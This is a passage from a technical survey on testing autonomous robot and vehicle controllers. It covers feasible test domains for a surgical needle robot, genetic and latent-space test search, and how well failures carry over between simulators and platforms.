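3. **Apply the robot constraints, C_robot.** At least one motor command must put the needle in that position without exceeding the motors' limits, moving the needle off the port or relying on a numerically unstable solution.
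4. **Keep the inputs that satisfy both.** These form the feasible test domain:

Ω_feas = {ω in Ω : C_task(ω) and some q in Q with C_robot(q, ω)}

Here Ω contains all candidate inputs, q is a motor command and Q contains all commands within each motor's limits. The software converts each chosen ω into a motor command, simulates the withdrawal and passes the tip's recorded path to the oracle. A run fails if the program crashes, the tip enters forbidden tissue, or the path between two recorded points crosses the wall of the eye outside the entry channel.

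Feasibility here concerns only the start of the test. The robot must be able to hold the needle in the starting position, but it may still fail to withdraw it safely. Similarly, in the braking example, vehicle B can drive at 15 m/s towards an obstacle 25 m ahead, so the test is feasible for B even though B fails it. Removing every test that B cannot pass would remove the evidence that B is unsafe under those conditions.

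### How much the domain helps

Jiang and colleagues compared their task coordinates with the Cartesian position of the needle tip and with coordinates from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions in which data vary. They applied PCA to a sample of valid motor positions. They drew random candidates in each representation until they had 18,412 valid tests.

| Representation | Candidates needed | Valid candidates | Total generation time |
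|---|---|---|---|
| Task coordinates | 18,412 | 100% | 2.15 s |
| Cartesian position | 384,270 | 4.79% | 12.43 s |
| PCA | 75,117 | 24.51% | 50.62 s |

The 100% follows from the method, which draws candidates only from inputs that have already passed the checks. The method saved only about ten seconds over Cartesian sampling for more than 18,000 tests, because the software rejects bad candidates before simulating anything. The saving would be greater if each check took longer, for example if staff had to try every starting position on a physical robot.

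The choice of coordinates also affected which failures the tests found. Random Cartesian tests produced 943 failures, all with the same pattern, in which the tip moves from inside the eye straight into forbidden tissue. Random tests in task coordinates produced 624 failures with six patterns. Geometry may explain part of this. The possible needle positions form a rough cone with its point at the port, and the half of a cone nearest its point contains only an eighth of the volume. Sampling evenly by volume therefore places far fewer tests near the port than sampling evenly by depth. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements partly reflect such differences in where the tests are placed.

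### Full coverage and missed failures

Jiang and colleagues divided the feasible test domain into 5,075 reference cells, each containing similar needle directions and depths, and measured coverage as the share of cells in which at least one test started. They compared three ways of choosing tests: random sampling, a traversal that runs one test in every cell, and genetic search, which varies and combines earlier tests to find more failures. The table shows the results in task coordinates, with failures grouped by the path of the needle tip up to the first violation.

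| | Random | Traversal | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 18,412 | 5,075 | 18,412 |
| Coverage | 52.22% | 100% | 11.72% |
| Inside the eye, then forbidden tissue | 609 | 455 | 16,027 |
| In forbidden tissue at the first recorded point | 5 | 0 | 392 |
| From inside to outside, missing the entry channel | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Inside, channel, then forbidden tissue | 2 | 2 | 31 |
| Inside, channel, outside, then forbidden tissue | 4 | 0 | 13 |
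| Inside, channel, outside, channel again, then forbidden tissue | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| In the channel at the first recorded point, then forbidden tissue | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Traversal visited every cell but missed four of the seven failure patterns, while genetic search found all seven and covered only 11.72% of the cells. One test cannot represent everything that can happen in a cell. Each cell spans about 0.8° in each angle and up to 2.9 mm in depth, a seventh of the available range. Starting positions in the same cell can therefore differ by more than the width of the 1 mm channel the needle has to enter.

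The comparison favours genetic search in three ways. Random sampling and genetic search each had four runs of 4,603 tests, while traversal had one run of 5,075. The coverage figures for random sampling and genetic search are averages per run, but their failure counts are totals over all four runs, so the four genetic searches together may have visited more than 11.72% of the cells. Genetic search also started with information from earlier experiments about where failures were likely.

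The number of tests explains much of the gap between random sampling and traversal. Failures outside the most common pattern made up 0.08% of the random tests and 0.06% of the traversal tests. They made up 2.4% of the tests in genetic search, so its advantage does not come only from running more tests. The seventh pattern appeared only once in 18,412 tests, and another set of runs could easily miss it. Still, a single missed pattern is enough to show that tests can cover 100% of a grid without finding every kind of failure.

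The mapping from task coordinates to motor commands also helps testers find faults linked to the machine's limits. Jiang and colleagues compared two versions of the controller, one with a known defect that appears only when two motors are near their limits and one with the defect repaired. In random tests, the defective version failed 3.33% of the time and the repaired one 3.39%. Genetic search, which ran 13 to 14 times as many tests near those limits, produced failure rates of 91.26% and 89.49%. Because the search deliberately concentrates on failures, its rates don't estimate how often the robot would fail in use. On another robot, the same needle positions would correspond to different motor settings, so tests that reach the limits on one machine may miss them on the other.

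### Moving the method to a seven-joint arm

Jiang and colleagues then applied the method to the Kinova Gen3, a general-purpose robot arm with seven joints. They kept the needle task and its coordinates but had to replace the parts that depend on the robot.

| Part | Five-motor robot | Kinova Gen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task coordinates | θ₁, θ₂, t | θ₁, θ₂, t |
| Checks on the path of the tip | Forbidden tissue and wall crossings | The same |
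| Inverse kinematics (from needle position to joint positions) | A formula with one solution | A numerical solver that picks the solution closest to the current joint positions |
| Execution | Simulated movement | Planned path only, through an adapter to the planning software MoveIt 2 |
| Reference cells | 5,075 | 68,334 |

A seven-joint arm can usually hold the needle in the same position in many postures, so the solver needs a rule for choosing one. That rule is part of the test, because a different posture could change the planned path and the verdict.

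On the Kinova, 17.15% of the 68,918 random tests failed, and the tests covered 63.78% of the cells. Traversal covered every cell, and 16.53% of its 68,334 tests failed. In about 70% of these failures, the planner produced no valid path. Only 5.2% of random tests and 4.5% of traversal tests returned a path that broke the safety rules. The Kinova's higher overall failure rate is therefore not evidence that it is more dangerous than the surgical robot, whose 3.39% failure rate under random testing came from simulated movements.

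The experiment shows that testers can reuse the task description, but not whether verdicts transfer. Jiang and colleagues built a new feasible test domain for the Kinova and generated new tests, but they did not compare verdicts for the same needle positions on both robots, so there is no agreement rate or count of false alarms or missed failures. To obtain these, a tester would have to run every test input that is feasible on both robots on each of them, and report separately the inputs that only one robot can realise.

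Such a comparison should use the actual angles and depths, not matching cells. The grid divides each robot's feasible depth range into seven equal parts. If one robot can insert the needle 20 mm in a certain direction and the other 12 mm, the middle of the range is 10 mm on the first and 6 mm on the second. Tests in matching cells therefore have the same relative depth but different actual depths, as with 20.5 m and 36 m in the braking example.

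The Kinova evidence is also limited because each strategy had only one run, and the software planned the movements without a physical robot executing them. The planner and the five-motor robot's software were both conventional. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the method could provide starting positions for testing learned controllers that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions. Such tests would need further coordinates for the scene's appearance, because identical needle positions can look different to a camera, and for the instruction's wording and earlier events in the run. The method also depends on correct constraints. If the robot model wrongly excludes a position that the physical robot can reach, a search of the feasible test domain will never include it.

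## Searching for tests that make the controller fail

The controller easily passes most tests in a feasible test domain, so those tests reveal little. Falsification instead searches for a counterexample, a run in which the controller breaks a stated requirement. Failing to find one does not prove that the controller is safe.

*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts falsification with methods that use a system's equations to calculate whether it can reach an unsafe state. Those methods work only for fairly simple systems. Falsification needs only a simulator, so it also suits large neural networks that nobody can analyse mathematically.

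### Scoring how close a run came to failure

Testers first turn the requirement into a number. Humeniuk and Khomh (2025), in *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, test a drone that must stay more than 1.5 m from every obstacle. They score each run by its robustness:

ρ = min s(t) − ε,

where s(t) is the drone's distance from the nearest obstacle at time t, the minimum is over the whole run, and ε is the required 1.5 m. If the drone comes within 2.1 m of an obstacle, ρ is 0.6 m. If it comes within 1.2 m, ρ is −0.3 m, and the negative value means that the run failed.

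The score shows which test came closer to failure, so the search can continue from that one. A pass/fail verdict would give the same result for a closest approach of 2.1 m as for one of 20 m. If there are several requirements, Humeniuk and Khomh use the lowest score. The scores then need comparable scales, because margins of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s may not be equally close to failure.

Testers also have to choose what the search varies. Many falsification tools vary the signal that the controller receives, such as the distance to the car ahead. Elimelech and colleagues argue that this does not work for cameras and laser scanners, because each image depends on where the vehicle has just driven. Their search instead varies the surroundings and lets the simulator produce the images. This also makes the tests easier to transfer, because testers can reuse a list of obstacle positions in another simulator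 or on a test track, whereas a recorded stream of images fits only one vehicle's path.

### One generation of a genetic search

A genetic search improves a set of tests, called the population, over many generations. The pedestrian-crossing test can illustrate one generation. Suppose vehicle B's controller brakes 1.2 s after the pedestrian sets off, and the requirement is that the car stops before the crossing line. The margin is

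ρ = d − 1.2v − (0.5v + v²/10),

where d is the trigger distance, v is the speed, and the part in brackets is B's stopping distance. For a real controller there is usually no such formula, and each margin comes from a simulation.

1. **Encoding.** The software writes each test as a list (v, d, w), where w is the walking speed. It calculates the pedestrian's starting distance, y = w·d/v, and rejects the test if y is outside the permitted 3–6 m. The population contains four tests:

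| Test | v (m/s) | d (m) | w (m/s) | y (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 10 | 30 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| T2 | 11 | 38 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| T3 | 8.5 | 28 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| T4 | 9 | 38 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 14.6 |

2. **Selection.** The software draws random pairs and keeps the test with the smaller margin from each. T1 beats T4, and T3 beats T2.
3. **Crossover.** T1 and T3 swap everything after the first value, which produces (10, 28, 1.3) and (8.5, 30, 1.5).
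4. **Mutation.** A random change raises the speed in the first new test from 10 to 10.5 m/s.
5. **Execution.** The new tests run, with margins of −0.9 m and 8.3 m. The first is a failure.
6. **Survival and archiving.** The four tests with the smallest margins form the next generation, so T4 and the second new test drop out. The failing test also goes into an archive with its recording. Without a check for near-duplicates, the archive would soon fill with slight variations of the same failure.

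### AmbieGen: one generator for a robot and a car

Selection, crossover and mutation do not depend on the machine under test. *A Search-Based Framework for Automatic Generation of Testing Environments for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) presents AmbieGen, a generator that uses the same search code for a thermostat, a mobile robot and a lane-keeping car. AmbieGen stores every test as a table in which each column describes one part of the scene. Crossover swaps columns between two tests, and mutation rearranges columns or changes a single value. The search also rewards a test for differing from its parent, which helps keep the population varied.

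Testers have to rewrite the parts that give the columns their meaning:

| Part | Mobile robot | Lane-keeping car |
|---|---|---|
| One column | A strip of the room, 1 m by 50 m, with one wall in it | One road segment |
| Values in the column | Direction, length and position of the wall | Straight, left or right; length or angle |
| Constraints | Walls must not cover the start or the goal | The road must stay on the map, must not cross itself and must not bend too sharply |
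| Simplified model | A route planner that knows the whole map | A simple car that steers towards the lane centre |
| Fitness function | Length of the planned route | Largest distance from the lane centre |
| Full simulator | Player/Stage | BeamNG |

They also need software that converts the table into a map or a road. Humeniuk and colleagues found this easy for the robot and harder for the car, because a sequence of turns has to become a smooth, valid road.

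AmbieGen uses simplified models because one run in a full simulator can take several minutes. Its simplified car model could drive 100,000 roads in about 23 minutes. AmbieGen then runs only the most promising tests in the full simulator.

In two hours, AmbieGen found an average of 14 failures of the car in BeamNG, the same as Frenetic, a tool built specifically for roads. Random search found 8. AmbieGen found more failures than random search because it produced more valid roads in that time, about 138 compared with about 65. Its valid roads were not more likely to cause a failure. Roughly 10% of them did, compared with 12% for random search. Random search produced fewer roads because it drew about 5,100 at a time and submitted only the one that the simplified model rated worst, while a genetic search of the same length returned about seven roads.

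A version that scored every road in BeamNG itself found significantly fewer failures than AmbieGen in the same two hours, presumably because it could try far fewer roads. For the robot, AmbieGen produced an average of 9 failures from two hours of test generation, and random search produced 2. Humeniuk and colleagues removed some waypoints from the robot's route to make its task harder, so these figures can be used to compare the generators but not to estimate how often such a robot would fail in use.

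None of this is clear evidence about learned controllers, because the robot used conventional navigation software and the car used BeamNG's built-in driver. That driver is the conventional controller from the SensoDat tests, although Humeniuk and colleagues describe it as a neural network.

### RILaST: a search among tests that are already hard

Humeniuk and Khomh propose RILaST, which changes the encoding of tests so that most points in the search space correspond to tests that resemble known hard ones. Without this change, swapping or altering single values often produces an easy or invalid test.

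To build this space it uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a test x into a list of numbers z, called a latent vector, and the decoder turns z back into a test. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − D(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the test accurately. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution of latent vectors, q(z|x), is from a standard normal distribution. Subtracting it keeps the latent space smooth, so nearby vectors usually decode to similar tests and random draws from the normal distribution decode to tests like those in the training data.

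The method has three steps:

1. **Collect hard tests.** A genetic search with a cheap score runs 50 times and supplies 10,000 tests. For the drone, the score is the length of a planned route around the obstacles. For the car, it is the sharpest bend in the road.
2. **Train the autoencoder.** This took about nine minutes.
3. **Search the latent space.** A second genetic search varies the latent vectors. The decoder turns each one into a test, the full simulator runs it, and the result provides the fitness value.

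A small change to one latent number can alter several properties at once. In one example, such a change turned a left-hand bend into a right-hand one, which would take coordinated changes to many values in the original encoding.

Humeniuk and Khomh tested RILaST on a simulated drone running the PX4 flight software and on BeamNG's built-in driver, neither of which is a learned controller. On the car, RILaST found 3 times as many failures as AmbieGen and about 3.5 times as many as two other specialised tools. On the drone, it found 4.6 times as many as a genetic search with the original encoding, but only 59% more than AmbieGen. TUMB, another drone testing tool, found a third more failures than RILaST, but its failures were much more alike.

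The method needs a separate autoencoder for each type of test, and the decoder sometimes produces invalid tests, such as ones with overlapping obstacles. But the scores that take little compute depend only on the obstacles or the road, and training does not use the full simulator. A tester with a second drone and the same kind of obstacle course could therefore reuse the autoencoder and repeat only step 3. The experiments covered one drone and one car, so they do not show how well this would work.

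### Simulating only the part that changes

The searches described so far simulate every new test from the beginning. Elimelech and colleagues avoid much of this work with a method they call meta-planning. They demonstrate it on a simulated car that a neural network steers and accelerates using images from a laser scanner. The car has to reach the end of a winding track without hitting the sides or any of three round obstacles.

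The search builds a tree in which each node contains an obstacle layout and the recorded drive through it. To add a node, the software picks an existing one, moves one or more obstacles and resimulates the drive from the moment the scanner would first detect the change. Until then, the controller receives the same observations and drives the same way. If a drive lasts 60 s and the moved obstacle comes into view after 45 s, the new test needs only 15 s of simulation.

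The software often picks the node in which the car came closest to a collision. It also picks other nodes, because small changes to a near miss may never produce a crash. Testers can start without any knowledge of the system and later add a measure of how close a test came to failure or how similar two layouts are.

Elimelech and colleagues report that meta-planning outperformed alternative methods on this car. Unlike the AmbieGen and RILaST results, theirs are evidence about a learned controller, but only for one simulated car and one task.

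Saving time this way requires a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and continue from there, and the drive up to that moment has to be repeatable. The CARLA runs in which identical scenarios diverged within three observations would be poorly suited to this. A physical vehicle cannot return to an earlier moment, so every changed test has to start from the beginning.

### Likely situations instead of the worst ones

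A search for the worst case may return a situation that the machine will almost never meet. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car travelling at 60 mph that swerves violently when it meets a farm animal. If the car will drive only in New York City, the tester would learn more from a milder swerve when a pedestrian steps towards it.

RoCUS samples situations that are both likely and revealing. The tester specifies how often each situation occurs, which is the prior, and a behaviour of interest, such as swerving. The software converts the behaviour into a score β between 0 and 1 and draws each situation with a probability proportional to

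prior × exp(−(1 − β)²/(2σ²)).

A small σ concentrates the samples on extreme behaviour. The figures below are invented for illustration, with σ = 0.2:

| Situation | Prior | β | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm animal at high speed | 0.1% | 0.95 | 5% |
| Pedestrian steps towards the car | 4.9% | 0.7 | 84% |
| Ordinary driving | 95% | 0.3 | 11% |

A worst-case search would settle on the situation with the farm animal, and plain random testing would produce almost nothing but ordinary driving. The software cannot list every situation, so it explores them by proposing small changes to the current one and accepting or rejecting each change according to its probability.

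Zhou and colleagues applied the method to learned and conventional controllers for a simulated navigation robot and a simulated seven-joint arm. In one experiment, they sampled obstacle layouts that let the navigation robot drive almost straight to its goal. For a conventional route planner, these layouts left a clear diagonal corridor with obstacles on either side. For another conventional controller, based on a mathematical formula, obstacles were slightly more common at the two ends of the corridor. Zhou and colleagues trace this pattern, which a search for collisions would not have targeted, to a quirk of the formula.

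The samples are only as representative as the prior they are drawn from. A delivery robot on a pavement meets pedestrians at different distances and speeds than a car on the road next to it, so a tester who moves from one to the other needs a new prior as well as new runs.

### Scenarios from language models

A language model can propose scenarios from a written description. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026, preprint) describes a system that does this on a laptop. One model receives the safety requirements and descriptions of the machine and its surroundings, and writes a scenario as structured text (JSON). A second model criticises the scenario so the system can refine it. A simulator then runs the scenario and returns scores. If the scores indicate an edge case, the system generates similar scenarios, and otherwise it tries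 something new.

The loop resembles a genetic search, except that a language model makes the changes. The model can use general knowledge, such as that puddles are more likely near drains, whereas a genetic search would place a puddle at random. The written descriptions also help engineers group scenarios by the conditions that triggered a problem.

Hodge and colleagues report that, in simulation, their method produced more edge cases and revealed more hazards than baseline generators. This result is not evidence that the scenarios would cause failures on a second platform. The JSON scenarios also need an adapter for each simulator and the same feasibility checks as any other test.

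### Why a search overfits

A search keeps any test that lowers the controller's score, whether the cause is a weakness in the controller or an error in the simulator. A longer search selects more tests that lower the score because of simulator errors.

Suppose that in random tests a drone's closest approach to an obstacle on the target platform is normally distributed, with a mean of 5 m and a standard deviation of 1 m. The source simulator adds an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m. The tester runs a number of random tests in the simulator, keeps the worst and repeats it on the target:

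| Tests run in the simulator | Closest approach in the simulator | Same test on the target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 m | 3.9 m | 1.1 m |
| 1,000 | 0.4 m | 2.7 m | 2.3 m |

The figures above are averages. With a required distance of 1.5 m, the worst of 1,000 tests clearly fails in the simulator but has only about a 4% chance of failing on the target. It is still well worth running, because a random test would fail on the target only about once in 4,300 attempts.

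A search can overfit to a controller in the same way. In the drone example from the previous section, the scoring rule that found the hardest routes differed between controllers on the same simulated drone. Retraining a network can also change its weak points, even if the vehicle and simulator stay the same.

Testers can look for overfitting before they transfer a test. If a failure disappears when an obstacle moves by a centimetre, the failure may depend on a rounding error or a rare coincidence of timing. If very different controllers all fail the same test, the cause may be the simulator or a task that the machine cannot perform.

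### Three ways to serve a second platform

After a search finds failures on one platform, testers can replay the failing tests on a second platform, use them as seeds for a new search there, or start over with a joint search that runs every candidate test on both platforms.

| | Runs on the second platform | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Only the tests that failed on the first | Failures that carry over | Missed failures, because tests that passed on the first platform never run on the second |
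| Seeding | A new search that starts from the old failures | Failures similar to the old ones, including some specific to the second platform | Failures unlike any of the seeds, unless the search also includes random tests |
| Joint search | Every candidate | Failures on both platforms | Failures on only one platform |

The failing test from the genetic search, with v = 10.5 m/s and d = 28 m, shows the difference between replay and seeding. When it is replayed on vehicle A, which has better brakes and a shorter delay, the car stops 6.4 m before the line, so the test is a false alarm. It is still useful as a seed, though a tester might discard it after the replay. The most demanding of the four original tests leaves A a margin of 9.8 m, so a search that starts from this test begins 3.4 m closer to a failure. Before seeding, the tester should remove any test that the second machine cannot physically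 run.

A joint search can minimise

max(ρ₁, ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the margins on the two platforms. The maximum is negative only if the test fails on both. This makes simulator errors less likely to mislead the search, because the same error would have to occur twice. It also doubles the number of runs and is rarely practical if one platform is physical, since every candidate, including the crashes, would have to run on it. Nor does it always add anything. Vehicle A always stops in a shorter distance than B, so any braking test that A fails, B fails too, and searching on A alone would be enough. A joint search is more useful when each platform has its own weakness, such as poor brakes on one and a poor camera on the other. Testers can also choose a simulator separately for each test, an approach the next section covers.

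AmbieGen's results suggest how well replay works when the source is very crude. The maximum distance between the simplified car's path and BeamNG's averaged 13.7 m. About 90% of the valid roads rated as risky using the simplified car caused no failure in BeamNG. A more accurate source should do better, but its remaining errors matter more as the search gets longer.

RILaST comes closer to measuring how much seeding helps. Humeniuk and Khomh trained one autoencoder on random tests and another on hard tests from the low-compute search. They then ran genetic searches in both latent spaces with the same budget in the full simulator. The best search based on hard tests found about 3.5 times as many failures on the drone and 2.4 times as many on the car. On the drone, the autoencoder trained on random tests did not clearly improve on the original encoding, so nearly all of the gain came from the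 hard tests.

The comparison excluded the time spent collecting those tests, which was 4.7 hours for the drone and 0.9 hours for the car. The drone search used 200 simulations of four to five minutes each, or 13 to 17 hours, and the car search had two hours. If failures accumulate steadily, the other searches would have found about a third more failures on the drone and about half more on the car with the extra time. Both increases are much smaller than the gain from the hard tests.

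In ordinary seeding, hard tests found by a search on another full platform form the first generation. In this comparison, the hard tests came from a score that takes little compute, and they were used to shape the encoding. To measure seeding between two simulators or vehicles directly, testers would give a seeded and an unseeded search the same number of runs on the second platform, repeat each search at least ten times and count the distinct failures. They would include the first search's runs in the comparison only if that search was done solely to supply the seeds.

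## Running the same tests in several simulators

Rerunning a test in a second simulator costs far less than running it on a physical machine. If the verdict changes, the first verdict depended on something in the first simulator, such as its physics, graphics or sensor models. If the verdict stays the same, the tester has some reason to trust it, although both simulators may have the same error.

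### 800 scenarios, each run in two simulators

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in a 2020 preprint, *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*. They tested PeVi, a pedestrian-detection system, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. PeVi warns the driver but doesn't brake or steer, so it is not a learned controller. In every scenario, a car drives along a straight street and a pedestrian crosses from the right. A genetic search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. It ran 40 times in each simulator and produced 400 scenarios in each.

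All 800 scenarios were critical, meaning the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian or the time to collision fell to 0.5 s or less. A critical scenario was unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues then ran each set of 400 in the other simulator.

| After the exchange | PreScan scenarios in Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Still critical | 275 of 400 | 276 of 400 |
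| Unsafe before and after | 78 of 229 | 212 of 236 |
| Safe before, unsafe after | 38 of 171 | 0 of 164 |
| Same safe or unsafe verdict | 211 of 400 (53%) | 376 of 400 (94%) |

The two simulators therefore agreed on 53% or 94% of the verdicts, depending on which search supplied the scenarios. In the PreScan set, 34% of the scenarios that were unsafe in PreScan were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, compared with 22% of those that were safe in PreScan, so a failure in PreScan only weakly predicted one in Pro-SiVIC.

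Most of the changes came from movement rather than detection. Of the 151 PreScan scenarios that stopped being unsafe, 106 were no longer critical because the car and the pedestrian didn't come as close in Pro-SiVIC. In the other 45 they still came close, but PeVi now detected the pedestrian. In the opposite direction, PeVi's detection never changed in a scenario that stayed critical. Borg and colleagues had removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes alike, but the pedestrians still looked and ran differently. Pro-SiVIC also sent its data to PeVi asynchronously, and about a fifth of the messages were lost, so the researchers ran each scenario there 20 times and used the most frequent result.

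An engineer would have drawn different conclusions about the cause of the failures from the two simulators. In PreScan, the car was driving faster than 18.9 m/s in 181 of the 229 unsafe scenarios. In Pro-SiVIC, the best predictor was the pedestrian's direction combined with a walking speed of at least 1.2 m/s. The only consistent finding was that PeVi failed in every scenario where the car drove at 72 km/h or more.

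The choice of fitness function also affected how well results carried over. When the Pro-SiVIC scenarios ran in PreScan, the pedestrian's smallest distance from the warning area in front of the car changed by no more than 1 m in 87% of them, but the smallest time to collision changed by more than 3.5 s in 49%. The time to collision comes from the simulated sensor, and PeVi sets it to 4 s when the sensor detects nothing, so one missed detection makes it change sharply. Borg and colleagues recommend fitness functions that depend as little as possible on a simulator's sensor models.

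### Searching in two simulators at once

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* follows their advice not to rely on a single simulator. It presents MultiSim, a genetic search that runs every candidate in two simulators and looks for failures that occur in both. The study tested three learned lane-keeping controllers: a vision transformer (ViT), DAVE-2 and TCP, which also receives a planned path. All three learned from a conventional autopilot's driving in the study's three simulators, BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity.

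MultiSim gives each road x four scores:

F(x) = (f₁(x), f₂(x), f_d(x), f_a(x))

Here f₁ and f₂ are the car's largest distance from the lane centre in each simulator, with a minus sign so that smaller is worse for the controller. The third score, f_d, is the difference between the first two, and f_a is the road's distance from roads already in the archive. The search minimises the first three and maximises the fourth. It works as follows:

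1. It draws 20 random roads, each described by five angles and five segment lengths.
2. The controller drives every road in both simulators, and the software calculates the scores.
3. Crossover and mutation produce new roads. A road ranks low if another one is at least as good on every score and better on one. The search replaces some low-ranking roads with random ones.
4. When the time is up, MultiSim keeps the roads on which the car strayed more than 2.2 m from the lane centre in both simulators.

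Suppose the car strays 2.5 m in one simulator and 2.4 m in the other on one road, and 2.9 m and 0.6 m on a second road. Only the first road counts as a failure. The ranking still keeps the second road because it has the better f₁, so the search retains some roads that fail in only one simulator. The joint search in the previous section, which minimises the larger of the two margins, would rank the first road above the second.

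To check the failures, the study grouped them by number of turns and sharpest bend, took up to three roads from each group and ran each road five times in the third simulator. A failure counted as valid only if the car failed all five times. Failures from a search in one simulator had to recur in both of the others, so every valid failure occurred in all three.

On average, 70% of MultiSim's checked failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in one simulator and 65% for digital siblings. Digital siblings, the method of *Two is Better Than One*, searches in two simulators separately and then reruns each set of tests in the other. The comparison with a single simulator favors MultiSim, because its failures had already recurred once before the check and needed to recur only once more. The number of valid failures is a fairer measure, and MultiSim's advantage is less consistent by that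 measure. For DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators.

The best pair of simulators also depended on the controller. With BeamNG and Donkey, 98.5% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98.1% for ViT, but only 25.9% for TCP. BeamNG and Udacity worked best for TCP, with 80% of the failures valid, but only 55% were valid for DAVE-2. The study suggests that BeamNG and Donkey differ more in vehicle dynamics, and BeamNG and Udacity more in graphics.

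The 98% figures may be high partly because Udacity is a lenient check, one that confirms nearly every failure on a road with hard bends. Udacity was used to check failures from BeamNG and Donkey, and in the study its car could not steer as sharply as the cars in those two simulators. A road where both of those cars fail will usually make Udacity's car fail too.

### What the second simulator costs

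Every candidate road needs two simulations, so a search tests fewer roads in the same time. For DAVE-2, the BeamNG and Donkey pair took on average 40% of the six-hour search to reach the first valid failure, while each single simulator took 22–26%. For TCP, the pair was faster, with BeamNG and Udacity together taking 31% of the 3.5-hour search and the single simulators taking 59–80%. The times vary a lot between runs, and the averages exclude the time needed to check the failures afterwards.

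Generating tests for the whole study took about 1,395 hours, and checking over 6,000 failing tests took more than 25 hours. BeamNG needed Windows and Udacity would not run on the Windows machine, so that pair ran on two computers, which added work.

To run fewer simulations, the study trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict from a road's shape whether BeamNG and Donkey would disagree. MultiSim then discarded any road with a predicted probability of disagreement above 0.7. The average number of valid failures per run rose from 23.0 to 25.3 for DAVE-2, from 15.5 to 15.8 for ViT and from 4.1 to 8.3 for TCP. The reported average gain of 38% therefore comes almost entirely from TCP, which had only a few failures in each of its six runs.

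The roads with predicted disagreements lay mostly between groups of roads that the controller passed and groups that it failed. Discarding these roads saves time, but a small change in the vehicle or the camera determines whether the controller passes them, and they may include failures that matter on another platform.

### When simulators share an error, or only one is right

The study treats a failure that occurs in all three simulators as a true defect of the controller. This works if the simulators' errors are independent. Suppose that, in each simulator, the controller fails on 10% of the roads it would handle in reality. With independent errors, it would fail in all three on only 0.1% of those roads. If two of the simulators always make the same errors, the figure is 1%. Udacity and Donkey may share errors because both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body.

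Simulators that omit the same condition can also all pass a faulty controller. The study aligned the three simulators to show an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather, so a controller that fails only in low sun or on a wet road would pass in all three.

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports such a case outside robotics and driving, from tests of AI agents that control smart-home devices. All 240 trials with a light passed in one simulator, but a camera watching the physical light recorded 42 brief failures. A second simulator agreed with the first on every case that both could run, so it revealed none of the errors they shared.

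Counting only failures that occur in both simulators can also remove real ones. Borg and colleagues describe PreScan as stronger on physics and Pro-SiVIC as stronger on sensors. If a pedestrian's clothing confuses the sensor and only Pro-SiVIC models that effect, the test fails only in Pro-SiVIC and the failure would be discarded.

Adjusting one simulator until the difference disappears does not help either. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025 preprint) ran the same learned controller for a four-legged robot in two simulators. In Isaac Gym the robot's body swung from side to side, and in MuJoCo its feet slid while it stood still. Both effects depended on how the simulator calculates contact with the ground. Changing a friction setting in MuJoCo almost stopped the sliding, but according to the preprint, the improvement came from unrealistic grip, not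 a better controller.

A failure that occurs in every simulator is a good candidate for repair. When a failure occurs in only one, testers should find out why before discarding it. They should give that simulator's result more weight if it models the relevant property in more detail than the others do.

### Choosing a simulator for each test

Multi-fidelity testing combines a fast, simplified simulator with a slow, detailed one that serves as the reference, whereas no simulator in an ensemble is the reference. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024), for example, uses simulators of different fidelity with Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model of earlier results helps choose the next test.

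Testing only in a simplified simulator can be misleading. *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?* (2026), a preprint, tested 16 navigation programs for a four-legged robot. A language model wrote the programs, so they are not learned controllers. It was given a research paper as guidance for half of them. In a kinematic simulator, which moves the robot without calculating forces, 6 of the 8 programs written with the paper completed all their trips, compared with 5 of the 8 written without it. In a physics simulator, the counts were 2 and 7, respectively. The results changed for six of the 16 programs, which was enough to reverse the comparison. Each program had only one run in the physics simulator, so some of the changes could be due to chance.

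Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, a preprint, describe a search that decides for each test which simulator to use. They applied it to two conventional or mixed driving systems, neither of them a learned controller:

| | Autoware Mini | FrenetiX |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Driving software with separate modules for detection, planning and control | A motion planner that generates and compares candidate paths |
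| High-fidelity simulator | CARLA, with a simulated laser scanner and rigid-body physics | BeamNG, with soft-body physics |
| Low-fidelity simulator | A simple simulator that supplies true obstacle positions | CommonRoad, a two-dimensional simulator |
| Scenarios | A pedestrian crosses the road; a slower car cuts in | A lane change on a motorway |

The low-fidelity simulators ran a test between 1.8 and 4 times as fast. SimFusion uses them as follows:

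1. **Paired runs.** Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and labelled each one "agree" or "disagree".
2. **Agreement classifier.** For each type of scenario they trained a classifier on these labels. From the scenario's parameters, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's trigger distance, it estimates the probability that the two verdicts match. It doesn't have to predict how the car will drive.
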